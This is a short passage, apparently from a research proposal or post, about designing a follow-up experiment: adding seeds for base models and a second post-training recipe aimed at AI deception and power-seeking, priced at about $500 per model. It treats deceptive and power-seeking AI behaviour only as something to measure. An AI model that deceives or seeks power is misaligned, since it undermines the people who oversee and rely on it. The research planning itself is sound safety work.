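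Researchers should therefore spend most of the budget on extra seeds for the base models, and the second post-training recipe should be the one most likely to erase the difference. Tice and colleagues used post-training safety examples that dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, but they tested for deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. A second recipe with examples aimed at those behaviors would show whether ordinary post-training can have the same effect as the added documents. At $500 per model, running it on all four existing base models would cost about $2,000.
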